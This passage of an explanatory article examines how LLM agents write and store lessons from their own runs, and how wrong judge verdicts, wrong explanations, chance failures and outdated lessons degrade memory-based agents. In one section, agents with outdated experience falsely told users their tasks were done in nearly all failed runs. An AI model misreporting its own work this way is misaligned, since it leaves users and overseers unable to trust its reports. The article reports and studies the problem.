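3. The same language model judges the run.
4. The model writes up to three lessons, following the instruction for successes or the one for failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. It must leave out the names of websites and the details of the request, so that it applies more widely.
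5. The system adds the lessons to the memory, together with the request and the full trajectory.

The judge's verdict matters most in step 4 because the instructions present it as a fact. If the judge marks the failed Lisbon booking as a success, the model has to explain why it succeeded.

When the judge's verdict is right, the lessons an agent stores can be useful. In one example, a user asked for the date of their first purchase on a shopping site. Without memory, the agent looked only at the table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. With a stored hint to check the full order history, it found the earliest order.

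On 684 WebArena tasks, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent with ReasoningBank used only about 4% more tokens per task than the agent without memory, partly because it needed fewer steps.

The design is still in use with much newer models. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) includes ReasoningBank among five memory systems for agents built on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. There too, the agent's own model judges each run. It receives only what the agent could see during the run, including any feedback, and not the benchmark's score.

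### Storing only successes

An older method, described in *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), stores short routines called workflows. A workflow for finding a project's top contributors, for example, might be to open the project's page, click "Commits" and then click "Contributors". The agent can extract workflows in advance from training examples, or from its own runs as it works. When it uses its own runs, it extracts workflows only from those that a judge has passed.

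Ouyang and colleagues compared the two methods on WebArena's 187 shopping tasks, first with successful runs only and then with failed runs as well. Without memory, the agent completed 39.0% of the tasks.

| Memory | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| ReasoningBank | 46.5% | 49.7% |

Lessons from failures helped ReasoningBank complete about six more tasks, but Agent Workflow Memory, which has no separate instruction for failures, completed about four fewer when it received failures.

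Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank both store a bad method when a judge marks a failed run as successful. When a judge marks a successful run as failed, Agent Workflow Memory only misses a workflow it could have used, but ReasoningBank stores a warning against something that works. A developer whose judge often rejects real successes, as some of the phone judges did, therefore takes a bigger risk by storing lessons from failures.

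### What a hundred verdicts put into memory

The ReasoningBank judge was 72.7% accurate on the shopping tasks. Many combinations of recall and specificity give about that accuracy. For example, if an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks, a hypothetical judge with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.68 would be 72.8% accurate.

| | Run succeeded | Run failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored as a success | 32 | 19 | 51 |
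| Stored as a failure | 8 | 41 | 49 |

More than a third of the runs stored as successes were failures, and about one in six of those stored as failures were successes. ReasoningBank can write up to three lessons from each run, so the 19 failures stored as successes could produce as many as 57 lessons. About 27% of the agent's tasks will begin with lessons from a mislabelled run if the system retrieves those runs as often as others.

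Other combinations with the same accuracy give a similar share of false successes. With a recall of 0.95, about 40% of the stored successes would be failures, and with a recall of 0.60, about 32%. The number of false warnings varies much more, from 2 at a recall of 0.95 to 16 at 0.60.

A lesson from a mislabelled run can still be right. If the judge passes the Lisbon booking, the agent's memory may then include advice to set the price filter before comparing rooms, which is reasonable whether or not the user can cancel. The judge may also be more accurate than 72.7%. WebArena's rule-based checks decide which runs count as successful, and Lù and colleagues found that such checks reject many runs that experts accept. Some of the judge's apparent false passes may therefore be correct.

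### The test with random errors

To find out how much judge errors matter, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the judge with simulated ones, which they created by randomly flipping some of the runs' true labels. A 90% accurate judge, for instance, gave the wrong label 10% of the time. They tested accuracies from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 100%, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on the shopping tasks.

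The agent's success rate was similar at all judge accuracies between 70% and 90%, and highest when every label was correct. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that ReasoningBank is robust to the judge's errors. Two of its developers, Jun Yan and Chen-Yu Lee, wrote in an April 2026 article that the agent's judgement of its own runs "does not need to be perfectly accurate".

The result is surprising because the simulated judges would have produced very different memories. If 40 of 100 runs succeed, judges at each accuracy would assign the following labels.

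| Simulated accuracy | Stored as successes | Of these, really failures | Stored as failures | Of these, really successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| 70% | 46 | 18 (39%) | 54 | 12 (22%) |
| 90% | 42 | 6 (14%) | 58 | 4 (7%) |
| 100% | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

As the judge's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, the share of false successes fell by almost two-thirds, but the agent performed about equally well. Perhaps it ignored lessons that didn't fit the task, as its instructions allow. Or much of the lessons' benefit may have come from facts that are true whatever the verdict, such as where a shop keeps its order history.

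But a test on 187 tasks can miss a fairly large effect. Memory added 10.7 points, or 20 tasks. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce later ran ReasoningBank six times on the same shopping tasks, using a different model and the benchmark's own labels instead of a judge's. The best and worst runs were 8 points apart. The researchers point out that earlier evaluations of such agents usually relied on a single run. If Ouyang and colleagues' agent varied as much, a single run at each accuracy could easily miss a loss of four or five points, nearly half of what memory added.

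The order of the tasks may also have helped. WebArena's default order tends to put easier tasks first, and a judge makes fewer false passes when the agent fails less often. With the recall and specificity from the example, 12% of stored successes are false when the agent completes 75% of its tasks, and 37.5% are false when it completes 40%. If the shopping tasks follow the same pattern, the agent built its early memory when false passes were least likely.

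### Errors that repeat

A more serious limitation is that the simulated errors did not depend on the task. Real judges tend to be wrong repeatedly about the same kinds of task, as Yue and Vance's judges were about the capitals of former states.

The same happens when judges grade what an agent has stored. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer factual questions and grade its own answers. Three GPT-5.4 models of different sizes then regraded the answers. The two strongest models' errors had a correlation of 0.69, and when all three models agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. The 21% is unusually low because these were hard questions that Haiku mostly got wrong, but the models still shared many of their errors.

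Repeated errors matter because a memory retrieves lessons from similar tasks. Suppose the judge passes the Lisbon booking, and the agent uses the stored lesson to make the same mistake in Porto, Madrid and Rome. If the judge errs at random 27% of the time, it has a 2% chance of passing all three (0.27³). Most likely it will fail at least one, and the memory will gain a warning about cancellation terms. Another judge could have the same overall accuracy but always overlook cancellation terms. It would pass all three bookings, and the memory would then contain four entries in favour of the same mistake.

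Ouyang and colleagues' test therefore supports the narrower conclusion that ReasoningBank tolerates a fair number of scattered errors on one set of tasks with one model. It doesn't show that a 73% accurate judge is good enough when its errors repeat. A harder test would mislabel whole kinds of task, for example by passing every run that breaks one of the user's conditions.

### When an agent overrates its own work

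Asadolahi and colleagues also measured the rate at which a model accepts its own wrong answers, which is 1 minus its specificity as a judge of its own work. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 accepted 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini accepted 54%. They warn against ranking the models by these figures because they didn't determine the correct answers in exactly the same way for each model.

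They then studied the effect on an agent that writes database queries. Their benchmark, BIRD, has 1,534 plain-language questions for the agent to turn into queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past questions, along with the queries it had written and the grades it had given them. It then wrote a new query, graded it as right or wrong, and stored it. A program checked the query against a reference answer that the agent never saw.

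The agent accepted 90% of its correct queries but also 76% of its wrong ones, so 42% of the queries it stored as correct were wrong.

Asadolahi and colleagues express the influence of a stored memory i as

influence(i) = π(i) · τ(Qᵢ)

where π(i) is the chance that the agent retrieves it, Qᵢ is its stored grade and τ is the trust that the agent places in a memory with that grade. An inflated grade can increase either factor. Some systems rank memories by grade, so the agent sees an overrated one more often. The database agent retrieved memories by similarity alone, like ReasoningBank, so an inflated grade could only increase its trust in them.

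The agent made more mistakes when it retrieved wrong queries that it had graded as right. Its error rate was 32% when none of the four retrieved memories was a misgraded query, and 61% when all four were. The memories may not have caused the errors, because a question that resembles four earlier failures is probably hard for the same reason they were. The pattern held at each of BIRD's three levels of difficulty, which makes this explanation less likely, but the levels are too broad to rule it out.

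### Do the mistakes build on each other?

If wrong memories cause new errors, and the agent stores some of those errors as correct, its memory could keep getting worse. Asadolahi and colleagues model this with two equations. Let p be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate is then

e = e₀ + κp

where e₀ is its error rate with clean memories and κ is how much wrong memories raise it. The share of wrong entries among newly trusted memories is

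q = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

where ℓ is the share of wrong answers that the agent accepts and s is the share of correct ones. The measured values were e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90.

When the memory starts clean, p = 0 and e = 0.32, so 28% of newly trusted memories are wrong. Raising p to 0.28 increases the error rate e to 0.43 and the share of wrong entries to 39%. Repeating the calculation gives 43%, then 44%, and the share settles at about 45%. That is well short of 100%, but with a large enough κ the share would keep rising.

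Asadolahi and colleagues take the closeness of 45% to the observed 42% as evidence that the mistakes compound. However, the agent without memory was wrong on 47.6% of the questions. If it had graded its answers in the same way, about 43% of the answers it trusted would have been wrong, even though it had no stored mistakes to affect later answers. Overgenerous grading alone would therefore produce a figure close to the observed 42%, so that figure is weak evidence of compounding.

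A third version of the agent gives better evidence of harm because only the grades differed. A program lowered a query's grade if it found signs that the query was wrong, such as an error message or an empty result.

| Agent | Correct queries |
|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% |
| Memory with the agent's own grades | 54.0% |
| Memory with flagged grades lowered | 56.9% |

Memory raised the agent's score by 1.6 points with the agent's own grades and by 4.5 points after the corrections. Overrated memories therefore lowered the score by at least 2.9 points, or about 44 questions. Asadolahi and colleagues tested two random task orders. The corrections added 1.9 points in one and 3.9 in the other, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

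These results are consistent with the ReasoningBank test, because the database agent graded only about 60% of its queries correctly, below the range of accuracy in which ReasoningBank's results were similar. Asadolahi and colleagues argue that an agent can safely learn from its own grades when answers that look right usually are right. Database queries are a difficult case, because a query can run without errors and still return the wrong rows.

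The number of memories retrieved may also matter. When Asadolahi and colleagues recalculated the effect using only the most similar memory, the agent's error rate was 15 points higher with a wrong trusted memory than with a clean one. With the eight most similar memories, the error rate was 33 points higher when all were wrong than when all were clean. On the shopping tasks, ReasoningBank's success rate fell from 49.7% with lessons from one past task (its default) to 44.4% with lessons from four. Conflicting or irrelevant lessons could also explain that drop.

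### Correct verdicts without better results

If wrong verdicts were the main problem, correct ones should make memory reliably useful. Ye and colleagues tested something close to this. They gave ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory the benchmarks' own verdicts instead of a judge's, because they had found the judge's verdicts too noisy and wanted to study the memory methods apart from the judge. They used a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and ran each setting three times. They also shuffled the tasks into two random orders, since real users don't make their easiest requests first.

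The table shows average success rates on all 812 WebArena tasks.

| Task order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| First shuffled order | 54.8% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| Second shuffled order | 54.8% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

In the default order, ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points higher than an agent with no memory, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.23). After three more runs of each agent, the gain was 1.4 points and the evidence was somewhat stronger (p = 0.07). In the shuffled orders, ReasoningBank scored an average of 4.5 points lower than the agent with no memory.

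On VisualWebArena, however, ReasoningBank scored slightly higher than the agent without memory, with 55.6% to 56.4% across all three orders against 54.9%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on WebArena, it gained 2 points in the default order and lost 1 in a shuffled one. Ouyang and colleagues had reported a gain of 7.2 points with the same model, using a noisy judge. The two experiments used different agent software and slightly different sets of tasks, but judge errors can't explain the smaller gain, because the experiment that found it used no judge.

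Ye and colleagues suggest that memory helps less when the agent is already strong. Their GPT-5-mini agent without memory did about as well as the best earlier agent with ReasoningBank. They also found that memory often made results vary more between runs. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. Chance events early in a run can determine which lessons the agent stores, and those lessons affect everything the agent does afterward. The increase in variation was weaker with other models, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro it appeared in only 5 of 12 comparisons.

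A correct verdict can still put a bad lesson in the agent's memory if the model writing the lesson doesn't know what the agent can do or what the user wanted, a problem Ye and colleagues call underspecification. The agent in their experiments could only use a browser, but the lessons often recommended calling an API, a way for programs to exchange data directly. Other lessons told the agent to ask the user for confirmation, although no user was there to answer, which could leave the agent waiting until it ran out of time.

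Ambiguous tasks caused similar trouble. One user on a shopping site wrote, "I have jaw bruxism problem, show me something that could alleviate the problem." The user wanted to see a mouth guard, but the agent gave medical advice without opening any product pages. The benchmark correctly failed the run. The model then stored a lesson about asking for a patient's symptoms and dental history before giving medical guidance, which is useless for finding products.

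### When the benchmark's verdict is wrong

The verdicts that Ye and colleagues supplied came from WebArena's rule-based checks, so some of them were wrong too. In one task, a user asked how much they had spent at a shop on 19 April 2023. The agent found no orders for that date and correctly answered $0.00. The check accepted only "0", so it failed the run. The model then had to explain a failure that hadn't happened, and it stored the advice to look for purchases made under other accounts, as a guest or through other shops.

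A check can also pass a run for the wrong reason. One task asked whether a university in Pittsburgh was within an hour's drive of the airport. The map site didn't show a route, so the agent took the coordinates from the page's URL and calculated the straight-line distance with the Haversine formula. It added about 30% for the roads, guessed a speed and answered yes. The check only looked for the word "yes", so the run passed and the method went into memory as a "robust" fallback.

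The answer was right, and an estimate is good enough when the drive takes about half an hour and the limit is an hour. The same method would be much less reliable for a user who wanted the exact driving time. But the agent kept using it, and the earlier the method entered the memory in a run of the experiment, the more often the agent retrieved it later. Ye and colleagues think this may be one reason results varied so much between runs.

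Because of these errors, the 4.5-point loss isn't an exact measure of what happens with perfect verdicts. Lù and colleagues' results suggest that judges could often mark successful runs as failures, and each such mistake would give ReasoningBank a false warning. The clearest evidence that correct verdicts aren't enough comes from cases such as the mouth guard, where the verdict was right but the lesson was still useless.

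Ye and colleagues tried to reduce the loss by showing the model the benchmark's scoring rules and any browser error messages when it wrote its lessons. They also told it not to recommend APIs or requests for confirmation. ReasoningBank's success rate rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second. They calculate that this recovered 31% of the loss. If the loss is measured against the agent without memory, the published scores imply a recovery of about 44%. The agent still did worse with memory than without it in both orders. Most developers also couldn't give a model the scoring rules, because real requests don't come with any.

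Ye and colleagues didn't repeat their experiment with a judge's verdicts, so it isn't known how much further the results would have fallen. A developer can measure the effect on a particular agent by running it on the same tasks with no memory, with a memory based on the judge's verdicts, and with a memory based on verdicts that people have confirmed. Each version should be run several times, with the tasks in random order. If memory doesn't help even with confirmed verdicts, a better judge won't fix the problem, and the developer should look at how the model writes its lessons. Ye and colleagues paid roughly $25 for one run of all 812 WebArena tasks without memory. At that rate, three runs of each version would cost a little over $225, plus the cost of confirming the verdicts.

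## How a wrong explanation is stored and reused

To write a good lesson, a model must correctly judge whether the run succeeded, work out why, and identify when the same advice will apply again. Good advice can also become wrong later. The Lisbon booking could leave a bad lesson in memory in four ways.

| Problem | What happens after the Lisbon run | Stored lesson | Later harm |
|---|---|---|---|
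| Wrong verdict | The judge passes the booking | Filter by price, take the cheapest rate and confirm | The next user who needs to cancel can't |
| Right verdict, wrong cause | The judge fails the booking but blames the website | Use a different booking site | The agent picks a non-refundable rate on the new site |
| Right cause, generalised too far | The judge blames the non-refundable rate | Never take the cheapest rate | A user who only wants a low price pays too much |
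| Once true, now out of date | The lesson is correct when the model writes it | Choose rates marked "Flexible" | The site now uses "Flexible" for rates that allow new dates but no refund |

A judge that always got the outcome right would prevent wrong verdicts, but it could still explain failures wrongly. Wrong explanations will remain common as long as judges name the wrong step in about half of failed runs. Checking a lesson when the model writes it also can't show whether a later change to the website will make it outdated.

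### How an old run shapes a new one

A bad lesson does harm only if an agent follows it. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how closely three agents follow their memories. One agent wrote code to answer questions about medical records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each stored past tasks along with its own outputs. For each new task, the system retrieved the most similar past tasks and put them in the prompt as examples.

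The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. It helps when the stored output is right, but when that output is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake. If the system then stores the new output, later tasks can retrieve two wrong examples instead of one. The researchers call this error propagation.

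Similarity between outputs is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. A comparison with error-free memory is more convincing. For the driving agent, Xiong and colleagues kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones. From the start, the agent did better with the corrected examples. When the system stored every run, or every run that a language model approved, the gap grew as the agent completed more tasks.

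When the system stored only paths close to the correct one, the gap closed instead. After about 2,000 tasks, the agent did slightly better with its own stored paths than with the correct ones, so a stored path doesn't have to be perfect to be a useful example.

The table shows each agent's success rate under four storage rules. All four started with the same 100 to 180 examples.

| What the system adds to memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
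|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that match the correct answer closely enough | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The agent did worse when it stored every run than when it stored nothing new, though only slightly worse on network attacks. Storing only the runs that a language model approved helped a lot on medical records, even though the model approved many wrong ones. The agent answered about 750 of the 2,392 questions correctly, but the system added about 1,780 runs to its memory, so more than half of the added runs must have been wrong.

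Most of these results come from GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, although GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern on the driving task. The agents also copied whole outputs, while ReasoningBank stores short written advice that the agent can ignore.

### When a failure is only bad luck

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested the lessons a model writes after an agent makes a sound choice that fails by chance. The right explanation in these cases is that the agent did nothing wrong.

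The study used 256 synthetic worlds. Each had a recurring task, such as sending invoices, and two tools that could do it at the same cost. A log showed how often each tool had succeeded in its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. The gap was always large enough that one more success or failure couldn't change which tool was better.

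In each world, Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent used one of the tools and either succeeded or met a temporary error. Nakayashiki assigned the outcome, so it was no evidence of whether the agent had chosen well. One of 11 models then wrote a lesson about the run, using ReasoningBank's instruction for successes or the one for failures. In a new session, the same model received the log, the result of the previous run and the lesson, and named the tool it would use first in the next run. Other sessions differed only in the note in memory, which could be an irrelevant fact or the lesson written after the opposite outcome.

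After a chance failure of the better tool, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of sessions when given the lesson from that failure, and in 0.4% when given an irrelevant note. When given the lesson written after a success, they also chose it in 0.4% of sessions. Every session had the same log, so the lesson added no new evidence about either tool. After adjusting for the small differences between outcomes that also appeared with an irrelevant note, the effect was 11.2 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 12.6).

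The effect of choosing the worse tool depends on how much worse it is. If one tool succeeds 88% of the time and the other 60%, choosing the worse one in 11.6% of runs lowers the overall success rate by about 3 points.

The lesson had almost no effect when the previous run had succeeded. Agents that had it chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of those sessions. A bad lesson could therefore remain in memory unnoticed until the tool next fails.

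Lucky successes did much less damage. After the worse tool succeeded by chance, the models chose it again in 0.4% of sessions with the resulting lesson and 0.3% of sessions with an irrelevant note. The models probably avoided it because the log showed that the other tool was better. An agent without such a log might be misled more easily.

### Whether the log ruled out a real fault

In half of the worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson's effect was 4.2 points in those worlds and 18.1 points in the others.

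Without the statement, switching tools isn't clearly a mistake, since a recent failure could mean the tool is broken. Most of the 11.2-point average therefore comes from defensible choices. But models with an irrelevant note saw the same failure and almost never switched, so the lesson still caused the switching. The 4.2-point figure is the better estimate of clear errors. Nakayashiki treats the split as descriptive because the two halves contained different worlds.

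### Differences between models

The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one. The last two columns are for lessons written with changed instructions.

| Model | Irrelevant note | ReasoningBank's instruction | With a reminder to judge the decision | Same instruction for both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
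| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

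Qwen and DeepSeek made more than half of the bad choices, so the average depends heavily on which models the study included. A developer should test the model that will write and read the lessons.

The lessons help explain the differences. After one chance failure, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure was "expected variance" and advised keeping the more reliable tool. Grok 4.7 wrongly blamed the choice of tool and warned against picking one from long-run averages alone.

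Qwen more sensibly advised trying the other backup tool in the same run if the first one fails. In the new session, Qwen misapplied this advice to a fresh run in which nothing had failed yet and started with the worse tool. Nakayashiki chose the Grok and Qwen examples by fixed rules from cases where the lesson changed the choice, so they don't show how common each mistake is.

A model that ignores a bad instruction may still follow a bad lesson. In some sessions, the note contained only an instruction to use the worse tool, with no reason given. Kimi K3 followed the instruction in none of 1,024 sessions and Grok in four, yet both followed lessons from chance failures more than 10% of the time. A test that used only bad instructions in memory would have missed the problem in these two models.

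### Changing the instruction for writing lessons

ReasoningBank's instruction for failures may encourage such lessons, because it assumes that the agent did something wrong. Nakayashiki tried two changes.

The first change added three sentences to the instruction. They told the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time, reminded it that one outcome proves little, and told it to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. This lowered the rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other change used the same neutral instruction for successes and failures and invited the model to say if nothing needed to change. This lowered the rate to 3.1%, but the study doesn't show which part of the change helped.

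Neither change worked for every model. The reminder hardly helped Kimi, while the neutral instruction almost eliminated its bad choices. The reminder worked better for Grok. Mistral improved little with either.

The new instructions might also stop a model from learning that a tool has broken, but Nakayashiki didn't test this. No failure in the study meant that a tool had really become less reliable, so a model that always ignored failures would have scored perfectly.

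The paper lists other limits. Each model read one lesson once and named a tool without using it, whereas a real agent retrieves lessons from a growing memory. No session received a plain record of the failure in place of the lesson, so part of the effect may come from mentioning the failure twice. Each model read only its own lessons, so the study can't show whether a model wrote them badly or read them badly. Nobody has replicated the study, and no outside human reviewer has assessed it. However, Nakayashiki fixed and published the analysis plan before collecting the data, so the main result wasn't picked from many afterward.

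### A correct answer that became a bad lesson

A lesson drawn from a correct answer can also mislead. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a case from an early version of their memory system, which they tested on WebArena. A user asked which GitLab repositories with more than 100 stars they had contributed to. There were none, so the correct answer was "N/A".

The model that wrote the lesson could see this reference answer. It stored the advice to return N/A if no repository passed the threshold. This advice is correct, but it doesn't help an agent find the repositories or check their stars. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved this lesson and answered N/A, although the correct answers named repositories. It failed all 24 attempts, eight at each task.

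In a later version, the stored lesson told the agent to open the user's own projects, sort them by stars and check the counts. The agent then succeeded in all eight attempts at each of the same three tasks. But Song and colleagues had both hidden the reference answer from the model that wrote the lesson and stopped using accidental successes as good examples. They point out that the comparison can't show which change helped. Because it compares two lessons, it also doesn't show how many of the 24 attempts would have failed with no lesson.

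Accidental successes gave the system many chances to store bad lessons. The benchmark's checks accepted 7,937 of the recorded runs, and a judge flagged 412 of these (5%) as successes without proper support. In 192 of the flagged runs, the expected answer included N/A and the agent had given no answer. Two people reviewed a sample of 94 flags and confirmed 86, so most of the flagged successes were probably accidental.

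Another lesson from the same system worked on one task but not on another. After the agent failed to work out a customer's spending on food, the system stored advice that included adding each item's share of the shipping cost. On a question about home decoration, the agent succeeded in all eight attempts with this lesson and in none without it. On another related question, the agent using the lesson split the shipping cost equally between items, which was wrong there, and failed all eight attempts. It had also failed all eight without memory, so the lesson did no measurable harm.

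### When one bad lesson produces another

In all these cases, an agent reads a bad lesson and acts on it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a further step that they call error reproduction. The agent follows a bad lesson, the system records the run, and a model later writes a new lesson from that record. The new lesson can contain the old error even if that model never saw the old lesson.

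The Lisbon lesson might lead to another bad booking in Porto, and a model might write a new lesson from that run. Deleting the Lisbon lesson would then leave the Porto run and the Porto lesson in memory. If propagation were the only problem, deleting the Lisbon lesson would be enough to stop further copying from it.

Wang and colleagues divide the chance of this happening into three parts:

P = q × α × η

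Here q is the chance that the runs used to write a new lesson include one in which the agent had an earlier bad lesson in its prompt, α is the chance that the new lesson is then also bad, and η is the chance that the system stores this bad lesson. If these are 50%, 40% and 90%, then 18% of attempts to write a lesson will both draw on such a run and store a bad lesson. A developer can reduce any of the three chances. For example, excluding runs that used a suspect lesson lowers q. The formula doesn't show that errors will increase over time, because all three chances can change as the memory does.

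There is limited evidence that harmful lessons lead to more harmful lessons. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored lesson as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least 5 points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on other tasks. In most of six settings, lessons with a flagged predecessor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 points. But even a good lesson will look harmful if it is about a hard kind of task, and so will the next lesson about the same kind of task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't establish a cause, and they don't report how many lessons the rates are based on.

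A more direct experiment tested whether storing lessons does harm overall. In both versions, a model could use past runs to write guidance for the current task. One version stored the guidance for later tasks, and the other discarded it and kept only the runs.

| Model and task | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 34.0% | 46.3% |
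| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding the guidance was better every time, and the difference was larger for the weaker model. The experiment can't distinguish reproduction from simple reuse, because storing the guidance allows both. Reproduction is still possible when the guidance is discarded, because a run shaped by bad guidance stays in memory.

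Stored lessons can still be better than no memory. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents that stored only lessons succeeded on 49.0% of tasks, compared with about 41% for agents without memory and 53.5% for agents that stored only runs.

In a small test on 30 tasks, Wang and colleagues also gave an agent deliberately wrong written procedures. It succeeded on 20% of the tasks with these, 23% with none and 40% with correct ones. Correct procedures therefore raised the success rate by 17 points and wrong ones lowered it by 3, although 30 tasks are too few to measure a 3-point difference.

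### Lessons that were once true

A lesson can become harmful even if no one made a mistake. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a calendar, a task list and an email service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants was called "attendees" in the old version and "guests" in the new one. If an agent used the old name, the service accepted the request but stored an event with no participants.

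Each of six models first completed a task successfully on one version, then did a similar task on either the same version or the other one. A third group did the second task without earlier experience.

Some documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, such as a priority from 1 to 4 with no indication of which end is highest. With this documentation, agents with up-to-date experience always succeeded, those without experience succeeded 63% of the time, and those with outdated experience succeeded 23% of the time. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks and agents with outdated experience in 26% to 49%. The 49% was for cases where the tool definition in the prompt already showed the new field or value.

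The experienced agents failed because they stopped checking the documentation. When only the documentation listed the fields, every agent without experience looked them up before its first attempt, but at most 6% of experienced agents did, whether or not their experience was current. More experience with the old version lowered the success rate, from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

In 347 of 348 failed runs, agents with outdated experience and complete documentation told the user that the task was done. A judge that relies on the agent's reply would pass such a run. The run would then add apparent new evidence that the old method still works, which can keep the outdated lesson in memory.

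Outdated experience did less harm when agents carried it in notes than when the earlier conversation was still in the prompt. In tests where the agent needed information from the earlier task, it lowered success by 20 to 30 points with memory files, retrieved notes or saved scripts, compared with 53 points with the conversation in the prompt. Between 60% and 73% of the memory files contained the old field or value. More general lessons might stay correct for longer, but ReasoningBank's released instructions are to prefer concrete procedures over abstract principles, and a concrete procedure is more likely to include a detail that changes.

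The services were small and synthetic, and each version changed only one detail, without causing an error message. A real service might reject the old request, which would alert the agent. Such silent changes are still plausible. Xu and colleagues found that some interfaces to the task manager Todoist treat priority 1 as the highest, while others treat it as the lowest.

### Why hand-written histories hide the problem

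Researchers often write the history they give an agent when testing its memory. Xu and colleagues compared such histories with ones the agents had produced, using the same tasks and complete documentation.

| Outdated history | Agents that checked the stored result | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 30% | 46% |
| Hand-written, with a check at the end | 84% | 88% |
| Hand-written, without a check | 17% | 58% |

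A careful researcher writing a history for an agent naturally includes a step where the agent confirms that its action worked. Agents given such a history copied this step along with the outdated request, and checking usually led them to fix the mistake. In the main experiment, agents that used the outdated request and then looked at the stored result corrected the error in 94 of 97 runs. A test using the researcher's history would have shown that outdated experience lowers success by 11 points, but the agents' own experience lowered it by 54.

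The check doesn't explain the whole difference. Agents given a hand-written history without a check succeeded more often than agents with their own history, even though they looked at the result less often. Something else about an agent's own history must make the agent more likely to repeat an old method.

Nakayashiki's previous runs were also scripted, but the models wrote the lessons themselves. They didn't see the scripted steps when they chose a tool, so they couldn't copy a check from those steps. To test how an agent handles outdated lessons, a developer should let it build its own memory with one version of a tool and then change the tool.

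## How to check, correct and delete stored lessons

A judge's verdicts may be reliable enough for reporting a success rate but not for storing lessons. In a success rate, wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out, and a developer can correct the total later. But a lesson from a wrongly passed run goes straight into later prompts, and no opposite error cancels it out.

### Before a lesson is written

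If 300 of 1,000 runs succeed, the judge from the earlier example passes 345 runs, of which 105 (30%) are failures. If a higher threshold lowers its recall from 80% to 50% and raises its specificity from 85% to 97%, it passes 171 runs, of which 21 (12%) are failures. The memory then gains 150 good methods instead of 240, but only 21 bad ones instead of 105. Without correction, however, the 17.1% pass rate would badly underestimate the true success rate of 30%, so storing lessons and reporting success rates need different thresholds.

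*MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system with a strict standard of this kind. Its judge scores whether the agent finished the task, the evidence supports the result, the actions were valid, and the experience would transfer to other tasks. If the scores are borderline or disagree, the judge rereads the run twice, once looking for evidence and once for risks. A lesson becomes active only if the run's average score is at least 0.70 out of 1 and the system's confidence is at least 0.60. The system rejects other lessons or keeps them as provisional, and the agent doesn't retrieve provisional lessons.

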